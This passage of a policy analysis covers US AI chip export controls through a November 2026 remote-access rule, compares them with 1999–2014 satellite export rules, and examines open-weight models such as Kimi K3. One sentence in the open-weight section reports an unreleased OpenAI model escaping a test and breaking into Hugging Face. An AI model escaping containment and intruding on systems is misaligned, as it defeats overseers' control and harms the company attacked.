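The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow a chip's connection, keep its computing power and go on selling it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced this test in 2023 with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries because Chinese buyers had been obtaining restricted goods through them.

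The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of advanced models. Eighteen countries would have had easier terms, while many others would have faced limits on the computing power they could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration told its staff before then not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

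The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. The rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half of that chip's US sales. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to US customers, so China could buy up to 850,000.

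Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission to buy the chips.

### The November 2026 rule

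Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS already required a licence if a Chinese company used over half of a data centre's computing power. But the operator of a site with 20,000 chips could rent 9,000 of them to a Chinese developer and stay under that limit.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 sets a much lower limit. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

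TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s.

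That is a small cluster. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 750 of them draw roughly one megawatt, about 1% of the power for a very large training run. The limit will therefore apply to Chinese-owned companies that could never train a frontier model. A higher limit would burden fewer of them but make it easier to assemble a large cluster from several rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let companies export more than twice this much computing power without a licence.

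The rule creates work even where no Chinese company is involved. Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed may need a new authorisation if their use changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them.

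The rule's legal basis is as uncertain as that of the June order on Anthropic's models, since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. Unlike that order, the rule is public and applies to every supplier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

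### Does the rule favour US cloud companies?

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, so a Brazilian hospital group with no Chinese customers needs a licence. American companies and their local subsidiaries are exempt as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month.

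This exclusion favours US cloud companies in those five countries. An American company can install new chips in Malaysia as soon as they arrive, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait, and may be refused. Customers who need computing power by a certain date have a reason to choose the American company. A few large American companies already control much of the world's AI computing capacity, so the exclusion concentrates it further.

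The advantage has limits. US companies still need a licence if their foreign data centres serve Chinese customers above the 12 million limit, and BIS may approve their competitors' applications quickly. BIS can also inspect and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one.

Nationality is still a crude test of trustworthiness, and BIS already uses a more precise one for the United Arab Emirates. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that approved recipients there can receive chips without a licence if all the users are approved too. A similar list of Malaysian or Brazilian companies that had passed an inspection could keep much of the security benefit with less harm to competition.

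SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, expected the Diffusion Rule to give large US cloud companies a larger share of the chips located abroad. BIS never enforced that rule, so nobody could test the prediction, and the November rule is too recent to provide a test. The best test would be to compare how much capacity American and local companies add in the five countries over the next few years.

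CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reported that Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026, and that Indonesia and Singapore had also based their AI plans on getting more computing power. CSIS warned that US restrictions on such countries could encourage an alternative set of AI technologies led by China.

### What American suppliers lost

The best evidence on suppliers comes from older and broader controls. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced when the US government added 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes to three lists of restricted customers. They used a database of business relationships to find the listed firms' American suppliers and compared them with others of similar size in the same industry.

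The suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms, as the government intended. They also dropped other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods to listed firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened their lending.

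These numbers are a poor guide to the cost of the AI chip controls alone. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not money the companies paid out. The study covers many kinds of goods, and most of its data come from before the first AI chip rule.

AI chip makers may also find other customers more easily. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed sales to China only if they did not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, a condition that would be unnecessary if chips were plentiful. SemiAnalysis, however, doubted that Western demand would replace lost Chinese sales. Nvidia has also kept part of the Chinese market. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

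Crosignani and colleagues also found that the listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign companies that the US rules did not restrict. For years they could buy more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Netherlands imposed its own limits under American pressure. The United States therefore lost sales in that period without fully cutting off the technology.

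### Smuggling and rented chips

Some chips reach China despite the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, among its most advanced, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because those that get through don't appear in customs records.

The case that drew the most attention in 2026 involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought over $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and denies diverting any to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

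Smuggling weakens the controls but also suggests that they have an effect, because buyers would hardly take the risk and pay middlemen for chips they could easily buy legally. The renting of computing capacity abroad suggests the same. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before the new rule arrived, and they would have had little reason to hurry if they had enough chips at home.

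### Chinese production and more efficient training

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a company blog post, cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make chips equivalent to about 390,000 H200s in 2026. Adding the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought China could import would have roughly tripled that supply. Introl also reports that 850,000 H200s would approach all the computing power OpenAI had in late 2025, so a year of Chinese production would be less than half of what OpenAI already had. These comparisons give only a rough idea of the shortage, because Chinese companies can also use older, rented and smuggled chips.

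Chinese production is growing quickly, however. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes new controls, states that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier. The article gives no source. At that pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips in 2026. That would mean either that the average Huawei chip does at most about a third of the work of an H200, or that the estimate of 390,000 H200 equivalents was too low.

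The controls probably helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from much of the Chinese market. But China might have supported its own chip industry anyway, and the growth of AI would have increased sales of almost any usable chip. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, though, make it harder for Huawei to produce better chips in large numbers.

Developers with few chips also have a strong reason to train models more efficiently. Crosignani and colleagues mention the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success as a reason to doubt that the controls preserve America's lead. The think tank CEPA describes another study that found that controls from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Like the research on suppliers, that study concerns earlier controls, so it is better evidence that export controls can spur innovation in general than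 that they do so in AI.

A more efficient method does not by itself make up for a shortage of chips, because rivals can use it too. If a method halves the computing power needed for a given model, a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, but a rival with 100,000 chips that learns the method can do what used to take 200,000 and keeps its tenfold advantage. The developer with fewer chips catches up only if it keeps the method to itself or if extra computing power brings diminishing gains.

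This evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI developers but also strengthened China's chip industry, which could eventually make the controls ineffective. How long the delay lasts depends mainly on how fast its factories improve.

### Training across many sites

A developer might get around limits on large clusters by combining many small ones. Large companies already train models across several data centres, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates the work. In decentralised training, many people or companies contribute chips and nobody is in overall control.

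Both methods can give each site a copy of the model and a different share of the training data. Each site adjusts its copy's parameters, and the sites then combine their adjustments so that the copies match again. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods let the sites train separately for longer between exchanges, which can reduce communication by a factor of 500.

INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, was trained over the internet as separate copies, which its developers combined only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of parameters takes up 20 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second would carry that in 160 seconds, or about 7% of the 38 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would need a connection 100 times as fast to send its parameters in the same time.

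Under the November rule, a Chinese developer might try to rent 14,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of 20 unrelated data centres. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", including digitally linked ones, so officials could treat these rentals as one. But the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and each operator would see only its own 700 chips. Operators would have to share information about their customers to notice that the rentals were connected. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

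Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. In 2025, models from decentralised projects performed worse than others of similar size, although the projects were mostly trying to prove that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues therefore expected export controls to remain useful. They also thought distributed training would strengthen the largest AI companies, which could use it to get around limits on electricity. Decentralised training could help smaller groups, but a dangerous model with no central operator would be hard to shut down.

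### States and companies

The controls probably keep the gap between the United States and China wider than it would otherwise be. They may also widen the gap between the United States and countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which now need American permission for chips that American companies can bring in without it. A government that wants to depend less on the United States has a reason to consider Chinese chips, even if they are worse.

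The November rule favours the largest American cloud providers. In chips, Huawei's growth makes Nvidia less dominant worldwide, but it may not give individual customers much more choice. In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules, so companies outside China could not freely switch. The chip market may split in two, with a dominant supplier in each part.

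Licensing can also favour large firms among both chip sellers and buyers. Tom's Hardware found that the January 2026 rule gave Nvidia and AMD a way to sell to China but restricted powerful chips made by smaller companies. Tencent and Alibaba together received approval for 225,000 chips, about a quarter of all those approved by May. This does not prove that officials preferred large Chinese buyers, since smaller companies may have requested fewer chips.

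### Bills before Congress in December 2026

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December. Concern about Megaspeed had increased support for the bills in both parties, but in November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had not endorsed them.

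The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. The act also covers remote access, so it could give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

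The Match Act would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose US controls on their companies if talks failed. Much of the cost would fall outside the United States, since ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill slightly to let foreign companies service restricted machines in China with American permission.

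The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips, which weakens that objection. Customers might still distrust chips that report to a foreign government, as some distrusted American encryption products with recovery features in the 1990s.

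The former congressman argues in Townhall that the three bills would make American technology more expensive and access to it less reliable, pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers. He compares them to the strict export rules on commercial satellites that he voted for in 1998 and now thinks helped foreign competitors.

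## US export licences for communications satellites, 1999–2014

In 1998 Congress passed a law, which a former congressman now regrets, that treated every American commercial satellite and satellite part as a weapon. Congress wanted to keep American rocket knowledge from China. In the following years, European manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts, and the US share of the market fell. How much the law contributed to this decline is disputed, because a telecommunications slump and stronger European competitors also reduced American sales.

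### A failed launch and a broad law

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral crashed soon after launch. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American company, then reviewed the Chinese investigation and suggested two other possible causes. Their advice was sensitive because knowledge that improves a space rocket can also improve a missile. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) recounts that the Defense Department thought the advice had very likely led China to the real fault.

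That year the government had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The new law returned them to the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. It also stopped the president from moving them again, a restriction that applied to no other dual-use goods.

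Loral and Hughes had broken existing rules by giving their advice without a licence. The law addressed this directly by requiring officials to monitor technical talks with many foreign launch companies. Reclassifying the hardware went much further. Chao (2009), who co-chaired a study of the rules for the think tank CSIS, told Congress that even a simple bolt in a satellite had become a munition, which people involved in drafting the law said they had not intended.

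### Licences for parts, talks and resale

An American company needed a licence to export a part, and it needed a separate agreement with the State Department to discuss the technology with a foreign customer. Until it had that agreement, it could not participate fully in a bid. The average wait for an agreement grew from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009) cites government auditors who found that the median wait for export licences in general doubled from 13 days to 26 over a similar period.

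The rules also covered American parts in foreign-made satellites. Under Commerce Department rules, a foreign manufacturer could usually export a product without US permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value. The munitions rules had no such threshold. In a hypothetical case, a French company that put a $1,000 American part in a $200 million satellite would have needed US permission to sell the satellite to Brazil.

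Officials rarely refused licences. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences in 2011 for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and about 4% with conditions. The remaining 0.3% (about six) were denied or returned for lack of information. So the burden on allied customers came mainly from delay and uncertainty.

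### Satellites without American parts

European companies used this uncertainty to market their products as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. One manufacturer redesigned a star tracker, a sensor that helps a satellite keep its orientation, to replace American components with French ones. Some American companies said the European Space Agency had paid for substitutes and had told European firms to look for suppliers outside the United States.

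Such satellites could also launch on cheap Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite without American parts that the European operator Eutelsat had booked on a Long March. China bid as much as 40% less than its Western competitors. An American manufacturer complained in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that his company, unlike its foreign rivals, could not offer these launches. The munitions list was only one obstacle, since sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 also barred Chinese rockets from launching American satellites without a presidential waiver.

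The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) has the most detailed evidence on how American suppliers reacted. The bureau's mandatory survey received 3,780 responses, 995 of them from organisations that had used the export system for space products between 2009 and 2012. Of the respondents, 336 said they had avoided exporting items under the munitions rules, and 128 said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors. One called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. A Canadian satellite supplier told another respondent that the magnets it wanted to buy were not controlled, but the respondent could not be sure and refused to sell them.

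Losing these sales also harmed US security. The Departments of Defense and State warned that when foreign manufacturers stop buying American parts, the US government learns less about what other countries are building.

### The burden on small suppliers

The 2007 assessment used a compulsory survey of 274 companies and business units, 202 of which replied. It divided them into companies that sold finished products such as satellites, makers of major components, and suppliers of simpler parts and materials. In 2006 the cost of complying with export controls was 1.1% of foreign sales for the first group, 1.9% for the second and 7.7% for the third. Many of these costs, such as training someone to understand the rules, hardly depend on how much a company sells.

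About a quarter of the suppliers of simple parts had considered selling only to American customers, and 16% of all companies had decided not to apply for licences in future. The figures may understate the effect on the smallest suppliers, since many let their larger customers handle the licences and may not have known which sales they were losing. Chao argued that the withdrawal of small suppliers was also a security problem, because the government already depended on a single American source for some parts.

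In the 2014 survey, 28% of universities that used the export system had altered their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. Few of these universities made products for export, but they could not freely discuss controlled technology with their foreign students and colleagues.

### How much of the loss did the rules cause?

The US share of the market fell by every measure in the 2007 assessment. The last row covers geostationary satellites, which orbit high above the equator and stay over the same point on the ground.

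| US share of | Before the rules | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The slump hit American manufacturers harder than others, so it also reduced their share. The Space Review reports that their average for 2001–2003 was 35% below that of 1996–2000. In the late 1990s they had built most of the satellites for new low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, and then those launches ended. Counting only geostationary satellites removes this effect, and by that count the US share of launches fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

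Timing explains some of the remaining ten points. Because a satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, many of those launched in 1999–2001 were ordered before the rules changed. Six of the ten points had been lost by 2001. If the rules caused none of that early fall, they account for at most the other four.

European companies had also become stronger for other reasons. Their governments invested directly in commercial satellite manufacturing and often preferred to buy from European suppliers. European companies introduced three new basic satellite designs in about five years, while American companies introduced none after 1999. The French company Alcatel increased its market share from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. It announced its ITAR-free satellite only in the early 2000s, so that product may not explain all of the growth.

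The companies' own estimates also suggest that the rules caused only part of the loss. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to the munitions rules from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. Average annual US revenue from making satellites had fallen by $2.4 billion since the late 1990s, so the reported losses would explain about a quarter of the decline. This share is rough because the reported losses include services and ground equipment, which inflates it, but exclude lost sales to customers who never asked an American company for a bid, which lowers it.

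Comparing the two licensing systems gives better evidence that the munitions rules did some harm. Companies reported lost sales equal to about 18% of their licensed sales under the munitions rules, but only 0.3% under the Commerce Department's rules. Products in both groups faced the same slump and many of the same European competitors. The two groups covered different products, though, and the Commerce group was small, with about $210 million in sales over four years.

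The 2014 survey estimated lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. That is less than the 2007 estimate, even though far more organisations replied. The rules may have done less harm by then, or customers who had already switched to European parts may have stopped asking for American ones.

The rules therefore probably caused a minority of the American losses in complete satellites. They may have hurt parts suppliers more, but the table does not show those losses because a satellite from a European manufacturer counts as European even if its parts are American.

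### China's progress

Market share cannot show whether the law achieved its purpose. Chao noted that Congress had clearly wanted to put national security before economics, and European companies could take American customers without China learning anything about rockets.

China's space industry grew despite the US rules. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted 15 commercial satellite launches by China between 2002 and 2008, including a communications satellite for Venezuela. Chinese engineers also introduced their own new satellite design in that period. By 2024 China was launching 68 rockets a year, according to New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*, a blog article that strongly criticises the US rules. That total covers all Chinese launches, so it is weak evidence about sales to foreign customers.

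The CSIS working group concluded in 2008 that the controls had not prevented the rise of foreign space powers and had sometimes encouraged it. Young (2009), another of its co-chairs, gave India as an example, although he accepted that such programmes would eventually have grown without the controls. Chao conceded that the rules might have slowed some countries or raised their costs. The group interviewed officials, foreign governments and companies but took its main industry data from the 2007 survey, so its findings on lost business do not independently confirm the survey's. Its members included former defence officials and people from satellite and component companies that stood to gain from looser rules.

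The 2012 assessment is more useful on security. Experts from the two departments examined whether each satellite technology was critical to American military advantage and whether other countries already sold something similar. They concluded that keeping ordinary communications satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". This was a judgement about risk rather than a measurement, and the administration had already begun reforming export controls. But the departments had less reason than manufacturers to play down the danger. They still wanted some controls, warning that even ordinary satellites could give a country with little space experience basic military communications or a way to jam signals.

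### The reform of 2013 and 2014

In early 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to decide which satellites belonged on the munitions list. The government published the new rules in May 2014 (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). The rules moved most commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts to the Commerce Department's list.

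Exporters could now send many of these items to 36 friendly countries without an individual licence. Where they still needed a licence, it was free and normally lasted four years. The 25% threshold for resale applied again, except for countries under US arms embargoes.

Satellites with military or intelligence functions, powerful imaging satellites and 16 critical technologies stayed on the munitions list. A 2012 draft set the threshold for many optical imaging satellites at an aperture of 0.35 metres, so that exporters could check a measurement instead of guessing what officials would consider military. Help with foreign launches and failure investigations, the kind of help that had prompted the law, also remained under strict control.

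The government continued to refuse exports to China. Under the plan in the 2012 assessment, a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a US licence to go there, which officials would normally refuse. European companies that wanted to use Chinese rockets therefore still had a reason to avoid American parts.

There is little good evidence on whether the US share recovered. New Space Economy describes a further easing of the rules in 2024 but gives no reliable before-and-after comparison. Counting satellites would be misleading because SpaceX has launched thousands for its own Starlink network, and these raise the American share regardless of the export rules, as Iridium and Globalstar satellites did in the 1990s. A better measure would be how many American parts European manufacturers have bought since 2014.

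### Satellites and AI chips

The United States aimed both its satellite rules and its AI chip controls at China, but also made allied customers ask for permission, which gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. The main difference is that European companies were already building communications satellites in 1999 and could replace many American parts within a few years, whereas buyers of AI chips have no comparable alternative to Nvidia. The chip controls can therefore delay China for longer than the satellite rules could, but allied customers who are refused chips also have fewer alternatives.

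Much of the satellite business that US companies lost went to companies in allied European countries, whereas the chip controls help Huawei, a company in China, the country they are meant to hold back.

That makes it important to be able to change the chip rules quickly. The satellite rules lasted about 15 years partly because only Congress could relax them, even after equivalent foreign products were widely available. The Commerce Department can revise its chip rules within months, but would lose some of that freedom if Congress wrote a ban into law, as the AI Overwatch Act would.

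## Open-weight models as a way of spreading capability

Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect to an export control. It raises the capability of everyone behind the leaders, including people unknown to the publisher. A prominent test began in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best American systems. Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

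Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), it scored 1,687 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,815, GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,748 and Claude Opus 4.8 1,600. If these scores work like chess ratings, judges would prefer K3's work to Fable's in about a third of comparisons. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output.

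The US government reacted with alarm. According to Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and reports spread that the administration might restrict Chinese models. A group of 179 startups and founders wrote to officials opposing a ban on foreign models. Days later, some of the largest American technology companies backed a second letter defending open weights in general.

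### What users gain and developers lose

A customer of a hosted model sends every request to someone else's computers. A hospital that downloads a model can instead run it on its own machines, keeping patients' records in the building, and train it further on its own data. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". A downloaded copy also keeps working if the supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt, and an order like the one that shut off Fable in June could not have disabled it.

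The developer can no longer see what people ask the model, repair a fault in every copy, cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew a model within hours in June. A company that rents out K3 can still screen its own customers, but anyone it turns away can download the weights.

The built-in safeguards can also be removed. In their November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China state that removing them from a recent model by Zhipu, another Beijing company, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer's power to cut users off protects the public from misuse, but it also makes customers dependent on the developer. Nobody has found a way to publish weights that gives hospitals permanent access without giving it to criminals too.

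Users who download a model are independent of its supplier only for the version they have, and that version becomes outdated. If open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones and a supplier stops publishing, its users will be 16 to 19 months behind a year later, unless another developer has released something better. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

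### How far behind open models are

One way to estimate the lag is to take an open model, find the closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between their release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this for hacking tasks. *Build an American Third-Path for AI* quotes its findings, which predate K3. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compared countries instead. Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cites its result in testimony to Congress.

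| Comparison | Who made it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models on hacking tasks, most of 2025 | AI Security Institute | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models on hacking tasks | AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Zhipu's newest model against Mythos Preview on building exploits | An American AI developer, September 2026 | About 5 months |

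Epoch's figure measures something different from the other three, although many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The House committees, which supplied the last figure, do not name the developer in their foreword, and a company that sells closed models has a reason to stress the danger of open ones. However, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did identify Zhipu's model as the open-weight model most capable at hacking so far.

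Five months is less time than Anthropic expected defenders to have. If defenders repaired half the remaining flaws every three months, as assumed earlier, they would have fixed just over two-thirds of the flaws before a comparable model became available to everyone.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. The midpoint of the institute's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. The gap shrank by about 30% if closed models improved at the same speed throughout, but it grew if they were improving more than 45% faster by the end, because 5.5 months of progress at the later speed would then exceed 8 months at the earlier one. Release dates also understate the developers' own lead, since they use their models internally before releasing them.

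The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. A change from six months to five matters to a maintainer racing to repair software, but it is weak evidence that the whole lead has gone.

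### Attacks and defence

The committees describe attacks in South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attackers used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

This is evidence that such models help criminals, but not that the attack depended on the weights being published. The attacker might have managed with other software. The attacker might also have used DeepSeek's hosted service rather than running the model on their own machines, in which case the developer could have monitored the requests.

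The evidence for defensive use is just as thin. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Thorbecke notes that Hugging Face said it used an open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, in its response. People responding to an attack have to examine malicious code, which filters on hosted models may block, so they have reason to prefer a model they control. But Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open weights, and it might have recovered just as well with another tool.

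Neither incident shows which side gains more. It would help to regularly count the open and closed models that investigators find in attacks, although attackers who run a model privately leave fewer traces of it than those who rent one. The benefit to volunteer maintainers is easier to see, because a downloadable model that matches Mythos Preview lets them search for flaws without applying to Anthropic. But attackers get the model on the same day, and somebody still has to fix the flaws.

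### What the House committees found

The two committees opened their investigation in April 2026 and published a report on 20 November. The report cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" actual use, because companies that run a model privately do not appear in OpenRouter's records.

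The figure could also overstate the use of open-weight models, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, whereas many large companies buy directly from one supplier. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large organisations, outside some niches. The chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients often asked about these models but that he did not yet see them "at scale".

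Counting tokens also gives cheap models more weight than counting spending does. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If closed models cost, say, ten times as much per token on average, open models with 60% of the tokens would receive only 13% of the spending (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 10)).

Thirty times is the largest difference in price per token, and the typical difference is smaller. If the cheaper model needs three times as many tokens to finish a job, a 30-fold difference per token becomes a tenfold difference for the job. The committees did not examine what it costs a company to run a model itself, so their comparison covers only hosted services.

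*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes the three companies that the committees studied. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models in real use, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each.

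The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its main model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on code. The public learned of the Chinese base model only after an outside developer identified it. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has announced no decision or date. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* points out that Anysphere's new owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models, so Anysphere also has a commercial reason to switch.

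Anysphere shows that open weights can spread power, but also that the effect may be brief. Open weights let the young company, which lacked the means to train a leading model from scratch, offer its own product alongside those of the companies it would otherwise have depended on. In August SpaceX bought Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion, and the capability passed to one of the largest companies in the field.

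The committees are not neutral. When they opened the investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner had already written to Airbnb about "large-scale theft" by Chinese laboratories. Republicans chair both committees, and the chairmen begin the report by comparing Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion replacing it. Outsiders cannot check part of the committees' evidence because it is classified.

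DoorDash's answers only partly support that comparison. Replacing one model that was deeply embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Replacing software also doesn't require physical work on masts. The committees' argument about tracing is stronger, because a company can rename a modified model and build it into a product without telling customers where the model came from.

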